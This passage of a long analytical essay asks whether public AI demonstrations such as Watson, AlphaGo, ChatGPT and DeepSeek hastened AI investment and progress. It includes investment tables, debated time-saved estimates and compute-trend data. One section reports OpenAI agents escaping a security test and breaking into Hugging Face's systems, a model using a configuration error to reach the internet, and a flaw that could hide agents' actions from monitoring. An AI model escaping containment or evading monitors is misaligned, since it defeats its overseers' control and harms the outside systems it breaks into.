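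Bob Kennedy, a Language Log reader, argued that the buzzer gave Watson an unfair advantage. Players who press before a signal light comes on are locked out for a quarter of a second, and people often mistime the press, while Watson did not. He thought the scores would have been much closer if all three players had answered every question. The match therefore showed that Watson could compete with champions, but it did not measure how much more Watson knew than they did.

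### Where the money went

Most of the visible spending after the match went into selling Watson, above all to hospitals:

| Year | Event | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tries to build a Watson adviser for cancer doctors | $62 million |
| 2014 | IBM creates a Watson business unit | $1 billion in planned investment |
| 2015–2016 | IBM buys the health companies Phytel, Explorys, Merge Healthcare and Truven | About $4 billion |
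| 2022 | IBM sells its health data and analysis business to the investment firm Francisco Partners | Over $1 billion, according to press reports |

The investment in the business unit included $100 million for outside companies that used Watson, one of the few clear cases of money reaching people who had not worked on the project. The health acquisitions were much larger but did less for AI than their price would lead one to expect. When IBM bought Truven for $2.6 billion, it paid the previous owners for an existing company and its medical data. Only what IBM later added to these companies' research could count as additional research investment.

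The M. D. Anderson project never advised doctors on real patients. University of Texas auditors criticised how the hospital had managed its contracts and payments, but did not assess whether the technology worked. The hospital had also changed its system for patient records, and the project's software could not use the new one. The project therefore failed partly because of how it was managed. But medicine was also a much harder task than Jeopardy!, because a quiz clue has one known answer, while doctors often disagree about treatment and patients' records are incomplete.

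IBM's shareholders did better at first. Marcus reports that the share price rose by almost 13 per cent in the year of the match and reached a record in early 2013. He does not separate Watson's effect from that of IBM's other businesses, which brought in most of the company's income.

### Where the people went

Ferrucci left IBM in 2012 for the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. He later founded Elemental Cognition, which Fridman describes in *David Ferrucci* as a company trying to build AI that understands the world as people do. Watson's success may have helped him raise money for that more general goal, but his company has not been among the leaders in general AI.

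Lieberman had hoped that the team would inspire young people to enter the field. Some students may well have chosen AI because of the match, but no widely cited study separates Watson's influence from other influences. Computer science enrolment at North American universities had already begun to recover before 2011, and the advances in neural networks came soon afterwards, so a rise in student numbers after the match would not show that Watson caused it.

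### Watson and neural networks

Watson was a collection of separate programs, and its makers had to adapt it at considerable cost for each new use. Lieberman had suggested in MIT Technology Review that a Watson win might support Marvin Minsky's theory that intelligence depends on having many different ways to solve a problem. But today's general systems are large language models, each a single neural network that handles many tasks, and they got most of their abilities from training one kind of network on more data.

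Some of Watson's techniques remain in use. Chatbots often search for relevant documents before they answer, and some systems produce several answers and choose the best. But researchers were doing both before Watson, and neither technique made language models general. Watson may have modestly encouraged this work by showing how well the parts could function together.

IBM's clearest link between games and neural networks is TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro built it in the early 1990s. Few people outside the field have heard of it, but researchers who later taught neural networks to play video games cited it as an important predecessor. Tesauro also worked on Watson's betting and other game strategy, but not on how it understood clues.

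There is also little sign that Watson's publicity helped neural networks get funded. The rush to hire specialists came after AlexNet's win in 2012, not after the Jeopardy! match. Neural networks had little to do with Watson's victory, so investors impressed by it had no particular reason to fund them. Watson could plausibly have helped indirectly by making AI seem like a good investment again, but so far there is no direct evidence that any major investor in neural networks acted because of the match.

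Watson's success may have slowed IBM's move to deep learning. The company spent years trying to sell the technology it had advertised on television, while Google and Facebook competed for neural-network researchers. IBM's speech researchers were among the early users of deep learning, but Watson remained the centre of the company's AI business. In 2023 IBM launched watsonx, which kept the name but replaced the quiz machine's approach with a set of tools for building on large language models.

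## AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek: who reacted and how

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Two days after the match ended, South Korea's government promised 1 trillion won for AI, and its president cited the match as a reason. By contrast, nobody has traced a major investment in neural networks to Watson's victory.

If politicians or executives say an event prompted a decision, that is better evidence than timing alone. But they like to present existing plans as responses to the news, and some react to an event without mentioning it. It helps to know what they were planning beforehand.

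### South Korea and the "AlphaGo shock"

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 possible moves, while a chess player has about 35. Looking three moves ahead means examining almost 16 million sequences in Go, compared with about 43,000 in chess, so Deep Blue's approach would not have worked.

For AlphaGo, Google's DeepMind laboratory trained one neural network to pick the moves worth considering. If it narrows 250 moves to five at each turn, looking three moves ahead means checking only 125 sequences. A second network estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo learned from human games and by playing against itself.

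In January 2016, DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in *Nature* and reported a 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui. The South Korean government acted only after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Publicity was probably part of the reason, but Lee was also a far stronger player than Fan, and many experts had expected Lee to win.

At a hastily arranged meeting on 17 March, President Park Geun-hye told officials and experts that AlphaGo had been a wake-up call, according to the Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. The government announced the same day that it would spend one trillion won, then about $840 million, by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, agreed to join a new research centre. According to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, Park credited the "AlphaGo shock" with persuading the country of AI's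 importance "before it is too late".

It is less clear how much of the money was additional. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published two days before the announcement, described ministries already working on AI. On 14 March, with one game still to play, the trade ministry told industry that it would raise annual research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion. The science ministry had decided to speed up its work on an "Intelligence Information Society", so that work must have begun earlier. Zhang (2016), in *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, linked that ministry's new AI programmes to a broader government agenda, the "Creative Economy". Some of the trillion won was probably planned spending brought forward, and some may have been existing funding that was relabelled.

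Korean companies also set up AI divisions or greatly expanded them after the match, according to Intralink, a consultancy. *Now it's personal*, a 2017 South China Morning Post article, lists several examples, including an AI laboratory that LG Electronics opened that June. By then companies all over the world were hiring deep-learning specialists, so LG might well have opened the laboratory without AlphaGo.

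Two Korean professors interviewed for the same article were unimpressed by the results so far. Park Dae-keun, an economist, said that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase, but that the country had not trained enough people to do the work. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing, saw little change, though he was glad that the government and businesses now understood AI's importance.

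Ten years later, a columnist in Asia Business Daily's *10 Years Since the 'Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo Moment'* asked why South Korea had failed to make full use of the "Lee Sedol effect". That may be too harsh, since South Korea and the United States have a similar number of notable AI models relative to population. Kwon (2026), in *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제*, a review of Stanford University's latest AI Index, reports five for South Korea, and Financial News (2026) reports 40 for the United States. But nobody has shown that any of the five South Korean models resulted from the 2016 programme.

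### China's "Sputnik moment"

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, at a tournament in China. Beijing blocked live coverage. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), following *The New York Times*, attributed the plan to a Sputnik moment. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI researcher, made the same argument in his book *AI Superpowers*, saying the match against Ke set off Beijing's rush to catch up.

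The dates do not fit this version well. Most of those below come from Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which sets the plan in the context of earlier Chinese policy:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2006 | A 15-year science plan sets up 16 "megaprojects" and promotes home-grown technology |
| 2015 | The "Internet Plus" and "Made in China 2025" programmes begin |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
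| April 2016 | Ministries issue a five-year robotics plan, and military researchers hold a workshop on the match |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 new megaprojects, none of them devoted to AI |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the 16th new megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its national AI plan |

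China had already made AI a national megaproject three months before Ke played, so his defeat cannot have started the country's interest in AI. At most, it affected the plan's final wording or urgency. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* links the match to the plan but acknowledges that the timing may be a coincidence.

Lee Sedol's defeat a year earlier is more likely to have influenced the plan. Ding cites two professors who advised on it and called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a Sputnik moment that made officials reconsider their AI strategy immediately. The military workshop is also good evidence, because it took place within weeks of the match and had the match in its title.

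But four months after that match, the government left AI off its list of megaprojects. It added AI only after the American reports came out, and some analysts have noticed similarities between those reports and China's plan. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose sharply after the first report, though the biggest rise of 2016 came right after AlphaGo's victory. The Chinese military had also been increasing its investment in AI since an American defence initiative of 2014. Ding thinks it is a reasonable hypothesis that China was imitating the United States, but warns that Western analysts may be assuming that Chinese officials interpret events as the analysts themselves would.

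Other specialists explain the plan without appealing to a shock. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, called it "old-school central planning", and DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* offers as one reading that the plan's drafters were manoeuvring within the bureaucracy. As an example of bureaucratic rivalry, Ding notes that an earlier AI plan divided responsibility among four agencies, while the 2017 plan placed the office in charge under the Ministry of Science and Technology alone. Officials competing for a budget have good reason to talk about a Sputnik moment, whatever first gave them the idea for a plan.

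AlphaGo probably raised AI's priority in plans that China would have written anyway. Private money was already arriving. According to Ding, Chinese AI companies attracted more investment from 2014 to 2016 than in all earlier years combined, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts China's share of global AI equity investment in 2017 at 48 per cent. The State Council's targets also mostly concerned sales. It wanted the core AI industry's output to grow from roughly 15 billion yuan in 2017 to 150 billion in 2020, which companies could achieve by selling face recognition and smart speakers.

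AlphaGo's contribution to general AI is easier to see in DeepMind's own research. By the end of 2017, its successor AlphaZero had taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, using a single method and no human games. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, claims that AlphaGo heralded the modern era of AI and still informs DeepMind's work on general AI. He co-founded DeepMind, so he is not neutral, but learning by trial and error did later become a standard way to train language models to reason. However, DeepMind could have developed AlphaZero without playing Lee Sedol in public.

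### GPT-3 and what ChatGPT added

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion adjustable values, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, and could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence into French, after seeing a few examples in the user's prompt. That was arguably a bigger step towards general AI than winning at Go. Programmers and journalists wrote excitedly about GPT-3, but the wider public and most companies took little notice.

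Few people could try GPT-3, because users had to join a waiting list until November 2021 and the website was meant for developers. The model just continued whatever text it received, so someone who typed a question might get three more questions back.

Specialists didn't need a public demonstration to react, because they could see from OpenAI's paper that larger models worked. Within a year, Naver in South Korea and Huawei in China had each announced a language model with about 200 billion parameters.

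OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free, ran in a browser and answered questions in conversation. It reached a million users in five days, according to Quartz (2025).

The public reacted to ChatGPT mainly because it was easy to access and use, and little of the reaction came from a sudden technical advance. OpenAI had built ChatGPT from a model that finished training in early 2022. It had offered developers models trained to follow instructions since January of that year, and it gave them a model closely related to ChatGPT two days before the launch. Anyone willing to open a developer account could therefore have seen most of what astonished the public that December.

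Access alone was not enough, though. Meta had put a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online in August 2022, and it attracted mostly mockery. By the time ChatGPT arrived, the models had become good enough for ordinary people to find them useful. A free chatbot built on the original GPT-3 in 2020 might have been received as badly as BlenderBot.

### What companies did after ChatGPT

The responses to ChatGPT were fast, but several of them depended on work that was already under way:

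| Date | Decision | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Google declares a "code red" | Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion | The companies had been in talks by October |
| February 2023 | Google announces the chatbot Bard | Google built it on LaMDA |
| March 2023 | Baidu presents its chatbot, Ernie Bot | Baidu had been developing Ernie language models since 2019 |

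Google's "code red" is the clearest reaction to ChatGPT. The company already had a system that could hold a conversation, but had given the public little access to it, partly because such systems make things up. ChatGPT's release led Google to conclude that it had less time to wait, so it launched Bard.

Microsoft's new deal with OpenAI after ChatGPT's release is weaker evidence of a reaction than its timing suggests. The company had first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that it was in advanced talks to invest more. ChatGPT may have made the deal larger or brought it forward, but Microsoft would very likely have signed one anyway.

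ChatGPT's effect on total AI investment is less clear than one might expect. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put private investment in generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, at $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Private investment in AI as a whole fell over the same period from about $103 billion to $96 billion, so investment in everything other than generative AI dropped from roughly $100 billion to $71 billion.

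These figures fit two explanations. Investors may have moved money from other kinds of AI into chatbots. Or the other AI companies may have lost that money anyway, since interest rates had risen steeply and funding for startups was falling in most industries. In that case, nearly all the growth in generative AI was additional investment in AI.

Much larger sums came later. The 2026 AI Index (Kwon) puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion, up 130 per cent in a year. That figure includes acquisitions, so it is not comparable with the private investment above. By then, chatbots had also been improving and gaining paying customers for several years, so investors had better reasons to spend than the excitement of December 2022.

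The money that followed ChatGPT went largely to general-purpose systems. By contrast, IBM spent billions on hospital data after Watson, and South Korea's trade ministry funded drones in response to AlphaGo. After ChatGPT, the obvious way to compete was to build a better language model, which can write, translate and program. Of the demonstrations so far, ChatGPT comes closest to supporting all four links in the argument, though the size of its effect remains uncertain.

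### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but decided not to release it because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race". He called the decision "very commercially expensive". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, as NDTV notes, about three and a half months after ChatGPT.

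Amodei made these remarks over three years later, and they flatter his company. Still, Anthropic gave up a commercial lead, so its leaders probably took the risk seriously. Their view and Goertzel's are informed opinion rather than measurement, but both held that a demonstration would accelerate progress, which he hoped for and they wanted to avoid.

Holding Claude back did little to delay a race, since OpenAI released ChatGPT within months. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, the fear of a demonstration affected OpenAI much as a demonstration would have. Competitors can't see a company's decision not to start a race, so they may hurry anyway.

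### DeepSeek and the market

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek published its method, let anyone download the model and offered a free app. According to Quartz, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's performance at a much lower cost and claimed to have trained its model for under $6 million.

A week later, on 27 January, the chip company Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its value, nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that if AI could be this cheap, companies would buy fewer chips.

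DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier, in December, with V3, the model from which it built R1. It had explained that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments. Share prices fell after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. As with ChatGPT, specialists had most of the information before the public did, and investors reacted when the public noticed.

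DeepSeek moved money in financial markets, which is different from changing research budgets. Three days before the market crash, Meta had said it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, mostly in computing, and it raised that range in April. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 4 February that it planned to spend $75 billion. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued that people would use more AI as it became cheaper. DeepSeek may have made some projects cheaper, but the largest companies did not cut their spending as investors had feared.

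Release plans changed more visibly. On the day of the crash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Few executives have so directly named a rival's demonstration as a reason, though he was describing bringing forward releases that OpenAI had evidently already planned. o3-mini came out that week, but it is a doubtful example because OpenAI had promised it in December for around the end of January.

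A few days later Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models that anybody could download, its first since 2019. DeepSeek was probably one reason, but Meta and Alibaba had been giving away capable models for longer and put OpenAI under the same pressure.

American Affairs, a policy journal, notes that politicians and business commentators widely called R1 a Sputnik moment, but considers DeepSeek's technical advances overstated. The phrase had changed meaning since Goertzel used it, because by 2025 many investors already believed that general AI was possible. R1 showed Americans that a foreign rival was close behind, which is more like the effect of the real Sputnik. Such a shock can make companies hurry even if they learn nothing new about what AI can do.

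### An incident that slowed work down

A public event can also slow progress. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety after the escape. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the company paused training aimed at new releases for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

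OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

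The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It therefore began around 20 September, days before newspapers reported it, so publicity about that incident cannot have caused it. Scrutiny after the July attack may have made OpenAI quicker to stop, but a company that finds its agents escaping has good reasons to stop training even without publicity.

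The attack also preceded unusually open calls for slower progress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. The same month, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the speed of development. Altman publicly agreed. Amodei also argued that AI across the industry was starting to help build its own successors, so the attack was at most one of his reasons.

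President Trump refused to go along, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Without government limits, a company that stops for long has to trust its competitors to stop as well, and OpenAI's second pause ended within two weeks. The new security rules may delay OpenAI more than the pause did, because it restarted training with internet access blocked, which slows some research.

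## How much time a demonstration saves

A few people have estimated how much sooner general AI will arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their estimates range from one week to sixteen weeks. All of them are judgements, because this effect can't be measured directly, unlike the length of OpenAI's second pause in training, which was 11 days.

### Two estimates for ChatGPT

The best-documented estimates come from an argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI against critics who thought it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

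One of them was Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong. In the comments under the post, he argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He put the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and reached that figure in four steps:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside companies such as Google.
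2. The total could differ by about half from year to year.
3. About half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well AI products did.
4. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so it could plausibly account for 8 to 20 per cent of the product-related variation, which is $10 billion.

None of these steps rests on data. The guess for new companies was close to the $96 billion of private investment that Stanford's AI Index later reported for 2023. Another participant doubted that four large companies each invested $50 billion. He calculated that this would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment at each company, when their entire workforces numbered 100,000 to 200,000. He thought $50 billion combined was more likely, which would bring the total nearer to $150 billion and make $10 billion a larger share of it.

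Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer had also affected investment, and he thought that crediting each of them with that much would explain far more variation than there was. He later conceded that this was too strict, because the effects of independent causes partly cancel out. Suppose investment typically lands $100 billion above or below what people expect. A hundred independent causes, each moving investment $10 billion up or down, would produce that spread, because their variances add (100 × 10² = 100²).

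Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 per cent. He thought an increase of that size would bring general AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if the increase lasted only one year. He guessed that the release as a whole brought general AI one to four weeks closer.

Habryka's own estimate was that ChatGPT saved 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the investment that followed it was three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. That alone would raise the estimate from 1–2 weeks to 3–10 weeks. He added the rest because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and because he thought higher investment in one year tends to raise investment in later years.

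He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after analysts reported that it had about 100 million monthly users. That was a weak reason, because user numbers measure attention, and the argument was about how much research funding that attention would attract.

### What would have happened without the release

The two men disagreed most about how far ChatGPT had brought investment forward. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people badly underestimated what language models could already do. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He therefore preferred to ask "how many dollars of investment how far forward in time" ChatGPT had moved.

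GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement by itself, ChatGPT brought the reaction forward by at most 15 weeks, just under the top of Habryka's range. Most of this head start would have to last until general AI arrived to speed up its arrival by even 12 weeks, the middle of that range. But many people first used GPT-4 through ChatGPT, so without the chatbot, GPT-4 might have attracted less notice.

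They also disagreed about how easily another company could have produced a similar success. Christiano thought that training a model on good sample conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF, and that the free, simple chat page mattered more. Habryka disagreed, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in February 2023 and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. If Habryka was right about RLHF, competitors would have needed longer to match ChatGPT, so its release saved more time.

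Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the money. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing laboratories, and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Someone replied that large companies often support rules that hurt smaller rivals more, and that a series of startling AI products might make the public want regulation. Neither estimated the size of this effect, which could work in either direction.

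### The estimate for Anthropic

In a separate online discussion in 2023, a commenter gave a larger figure for a different cause, guessing that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. He expected the effect to grow, because releasing a product early brings in money and talent sooner, and AI eventually helps with AI research.

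The post calls this a big leap. It argues that the leading laboratories already had enough money to work at full speed during the months in question, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive if ChatGPT had come out later. It also argues that the effect probably could not grow, because if every later product and investment comes three months early, advanced AI also comes only three months early.

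His reply is persuasive unless early excitement also makes investment grow faster afterwards. Whether it does depends on what investors respond to. If they need time to react after first noticing AI, an earlier release lets them invest sooner. If they respond to how good the best systems are, the date of one release makes little difference. He suspected that investors do some of both.

### From money to months

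A simple formula can show whether these estimates are consistent with the amounts of money involved. Suppose general AI needs a certain amount of some input, such as computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. If the input still has to increase by a factor of *R* and grows by a factor of *G* each year, the wait is ln(*R*)/ln(*G*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If an event permanently raises the input by a fraction *f*, the factor by which the input must still grow falls from *R* to *R*/(1 + *f*). General AI then arrives ln(1 + *f*)/ln(*G*) years earlier, where *G* is the input's annual growth factor. This saving doesn't depend on *R*, so it is the same whether general AI is three or thirty years away.

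If the input grows fivefold a year, a 5 per cent rise saves ln(1.05)/ln(5) = 0.030 years, or about 11 days, and a 2 per cent rise saves about 4 days. This range is slightly less than the one to two weeks that Christiano gave. Doubling the input saves about five months, the time it would have taken to double anyway.

The formula also works in reverse, and shows how big an increase each estimate would require:

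| Estimate | Time saved | Lasting increase needed if the input grows fivefold a year | If it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 3–13% | 1–5% |
| Habryka, ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks | 28–64% | 11–24% |
| Online comment, Anthropic's existence | 3–5 months | 50–96% | 19–33% |

At fivefold growth, Anthropic would have had to raise the whole field's useful input by at least half, and keep it that much higher, to save three to five months. That is hard to believe of a company that had only just released its first chatbot. Habryka's estimate is less extreme, but $10 billion of ordinary investment would fall far short of it too. The estimate could hold only if the money was unusually well aimed or if ChatGPT changed how fast investment grows.

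An increase in the growth rate can save much more time. Suppose the input still has to increase a thousandfold. This takes 4.29 years if the input grows fivefold a year and 3.86 years if it grows sixfold, a saving of about five months. In this case, the saving is larger when general AI is further away, because the effect of faster growth accumulates for longer.

Pull-forward shrinks all these savings:

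| What the event does | All of the change is additional | Half of it is additional | All of it would have come a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the input by 5% | 11 days | 6 days | None |
| Doubles the input | 5.2 months | 3.0 months | None |
| Raises growth from fivefold to sixfold a year | 5.2 months | 2.9 months | 1.2 months |

The last column assumes that general AI is more than a year away. A one-off increase that would have happened within a year anyway then saves no time, because the input is back on its old path before general AI arrives. A year of faster growth leaves the input 20 per cent higher, and it stays above its old path. In practice, even a one-off increase could have lasting benefits, such as trained staff or an early discovery.

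Holding back a demonstration could also make growth faster later. Christiano argued that if people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less now but catch up more abruptly when they learn how good it is. He thought this catch-up would cancel most of the delay. If so, the early release of a product such as ChatGPT would save much less time than one would guess from the initial surge in investment.

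The formula also overestimates the time a demonstration saves because it counts all extra money as useful input. If two companies each pay for nearly the same training run, spending doubles but neither gets a more powerful model. And if general AI requires an idea that nobody has had, more computing power won't produce it by a predictable date.

### Davidson's wake-up

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents a more detailed model in which investors react to what AI can do. Davidson published it at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. The model tracks the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the quality of the training methods multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys and the dollars spent.

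Davidson guessed that with the methods of 2020, training an AI to do every cognitive task in the economy would take 10³⁶ calculations. Training one to do a fifth of those tasks, by economic value, would take a ten-thousandth as many. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some of the research that improves AI.

Investment speeds up at a point he calls "wake-up", when AI could readily automate 6 per cent of tasks. From then on, hardware research grows by 17 per cent a year instead of about 4, and the software research workforce grows by 25 per cent instead of 20. Companies also put a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips into the largest training run.

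He mentions two possible triggers, AI companies reinvesting their revenue and impressive demos attracting outside money, but models neither in detail. The 6 per cent is his best guess. In the model, wake-up depends on what AI can do, not on who has seen it, so a demonstration that convinces investors early would amount to lowering the threshold.

By a rough calculation, a demonstration that brings the wake-up forward by a year could save about five months, if general AI arrives while the largest run's share of chips is still rising. After the wake-up, that share about doubles each year, and effective compute grows fivefold. (Davidson describes the share as tripling, but the growth rate in his calculation is closer to a doubling.) If the share would have stayed level for another year without the demonstration, waking up a year early doubles the largest run, which is equivalent to about five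 months of growth in effective compute.

But the share has a limit. Davidson expected that in 2030 it would still have room to grow 10- to 100-fold, which would take roughly three to six years. Once it reaches the limit, it would be the same with or without the early start, so that part of the gain disappears. The remaining gain is mostly an extra year of faster research. If software improves by 31 per cent in that year instead of 25, and effective compute is by then growing 2.5-fold a year, the faster research saves about 25 days.

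Hardware research responds slowly to extra spending because its results depend on the total amount of research ever done. In Davidson's example, growth in annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 per cent a year, but the accumulated total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10 per cent a year. Even a very persuasive demonstration would therefore take a long time to produce much better chips.

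Most of the acceleration in the model comes from AI doing useful work. In the best-guess scenario, going from AI that can do a fifth of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years if AI helps. A quiz machine that impresses investors but can't help with research would speed up progress only by increasing human investment.

The model assumes that improving and enlarging existing systems will lead to general AI, so it cannot test the case Goertzel and Pitt allowed for, in which a demonstration brings in money but severe technical bottlenecks remain. Davidson called his own probabilities "massively in flux". His median date for general AI was 2043, but the uncertainty spans decades, far more than the months by which an earlier wake-up could change that date.

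### Looking for breaks in the trends

If a demonstration had a large effect on progress, the trend should change some time after it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated how much computing power developers had used to train 123 important AI systems since 1952. They found two breaks. The right-hand column below applies the formula to their growth rates:

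| Systems | Period | Time for training compute to double | Time saved by a lasting 5% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 46 days |
| Ordinary | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 12 days |
| Largest | September 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 21 days |

The same percentage increase saves more time when growth is slow. If computing power was what the field lacked, a demonstration that brought in 5 per cent more of it would have saved almost four times as much time in the 1990s as in the 2010s.

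People often date the first break to 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. Researchers had trained neural networks on graphics processors since at least 2006, and by 2010 they had built high-performing networks about as deep as AlexNet. Speech researchers also came to believe in deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before the ImageNet result. If the break came in 2010, neither Watson's 2011 match nor AlexNet could have caused it.

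The evidence that the new era began in 2010 is not decisive, because the growth rates barely change if it starts in 2012 instead. The data show no sudden jump at either date. AlexNet could have helped sustain the faster trend, but cheaper graphics processors and better results from neural networks are enough to explain why the trend began.

The second break came in late 2015, when a few systems, starting with AlphaGo, began to use 10 to 100 times as much computing power as expected from the trend. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo before the public heard of it in January 2016, so the reaction to its victory over Lee Sedol cannot have caused the break, though the prospect of a famous match may have encouraged DeepMind to spend so much. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the new trend to the larger budgets of big companies.

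There is also little sign that training compute grew faster after the match. For ordinary systems, it doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. Among the systems that used the most compute, growth seems to have stalled. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis which found that GPT-3, the most demanding model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. But AlphaGo Zero was unusually demanding for its time, so comparing later models with it makes growth look slower than it was.

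The large-scale trend is based on fewer than 20 systems, which Sevilla and colleagues first picked out by eye. Their data end in early 2022, too early to show any effect of ChatGPT.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The 20 months to December 2025 therefore brought about as much progress as 38 months at the old rate, a gain of 18 months.

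ChatGPT's release, 17 months before the break, could have contributed. Companies needed time to raise money, order chips, build data centres and train larger models, so a delay of that length is plausible. If ChatGPT was responsible for a tenth of the gain, it had saved nearly two months by the end of 2025, close to the bottom of Habryka's range. But the index does not show whether its share was a tenth, a half or zero.

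A technical change fits the date more closely. In September 2024 OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and other companies soon followed with their own. o1's release came five months after the estimated break, but the index gains a point only when a company releases a model, so the date of the break is imprecise. OpenAI was already working on reasoning in 2023. Money attracted by ChatGPT may have helped pay for that work, in which case the public event and the technical change are not separate explanations.

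The ARC Prize is a less likely cause of the acceleration because it opened in June 2024, two months after the estimated break. DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025 but did not lead to a visible further acceleration. A later Epoch update, with data to September 2026, put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Break | Public events | Technical and commercial changes |
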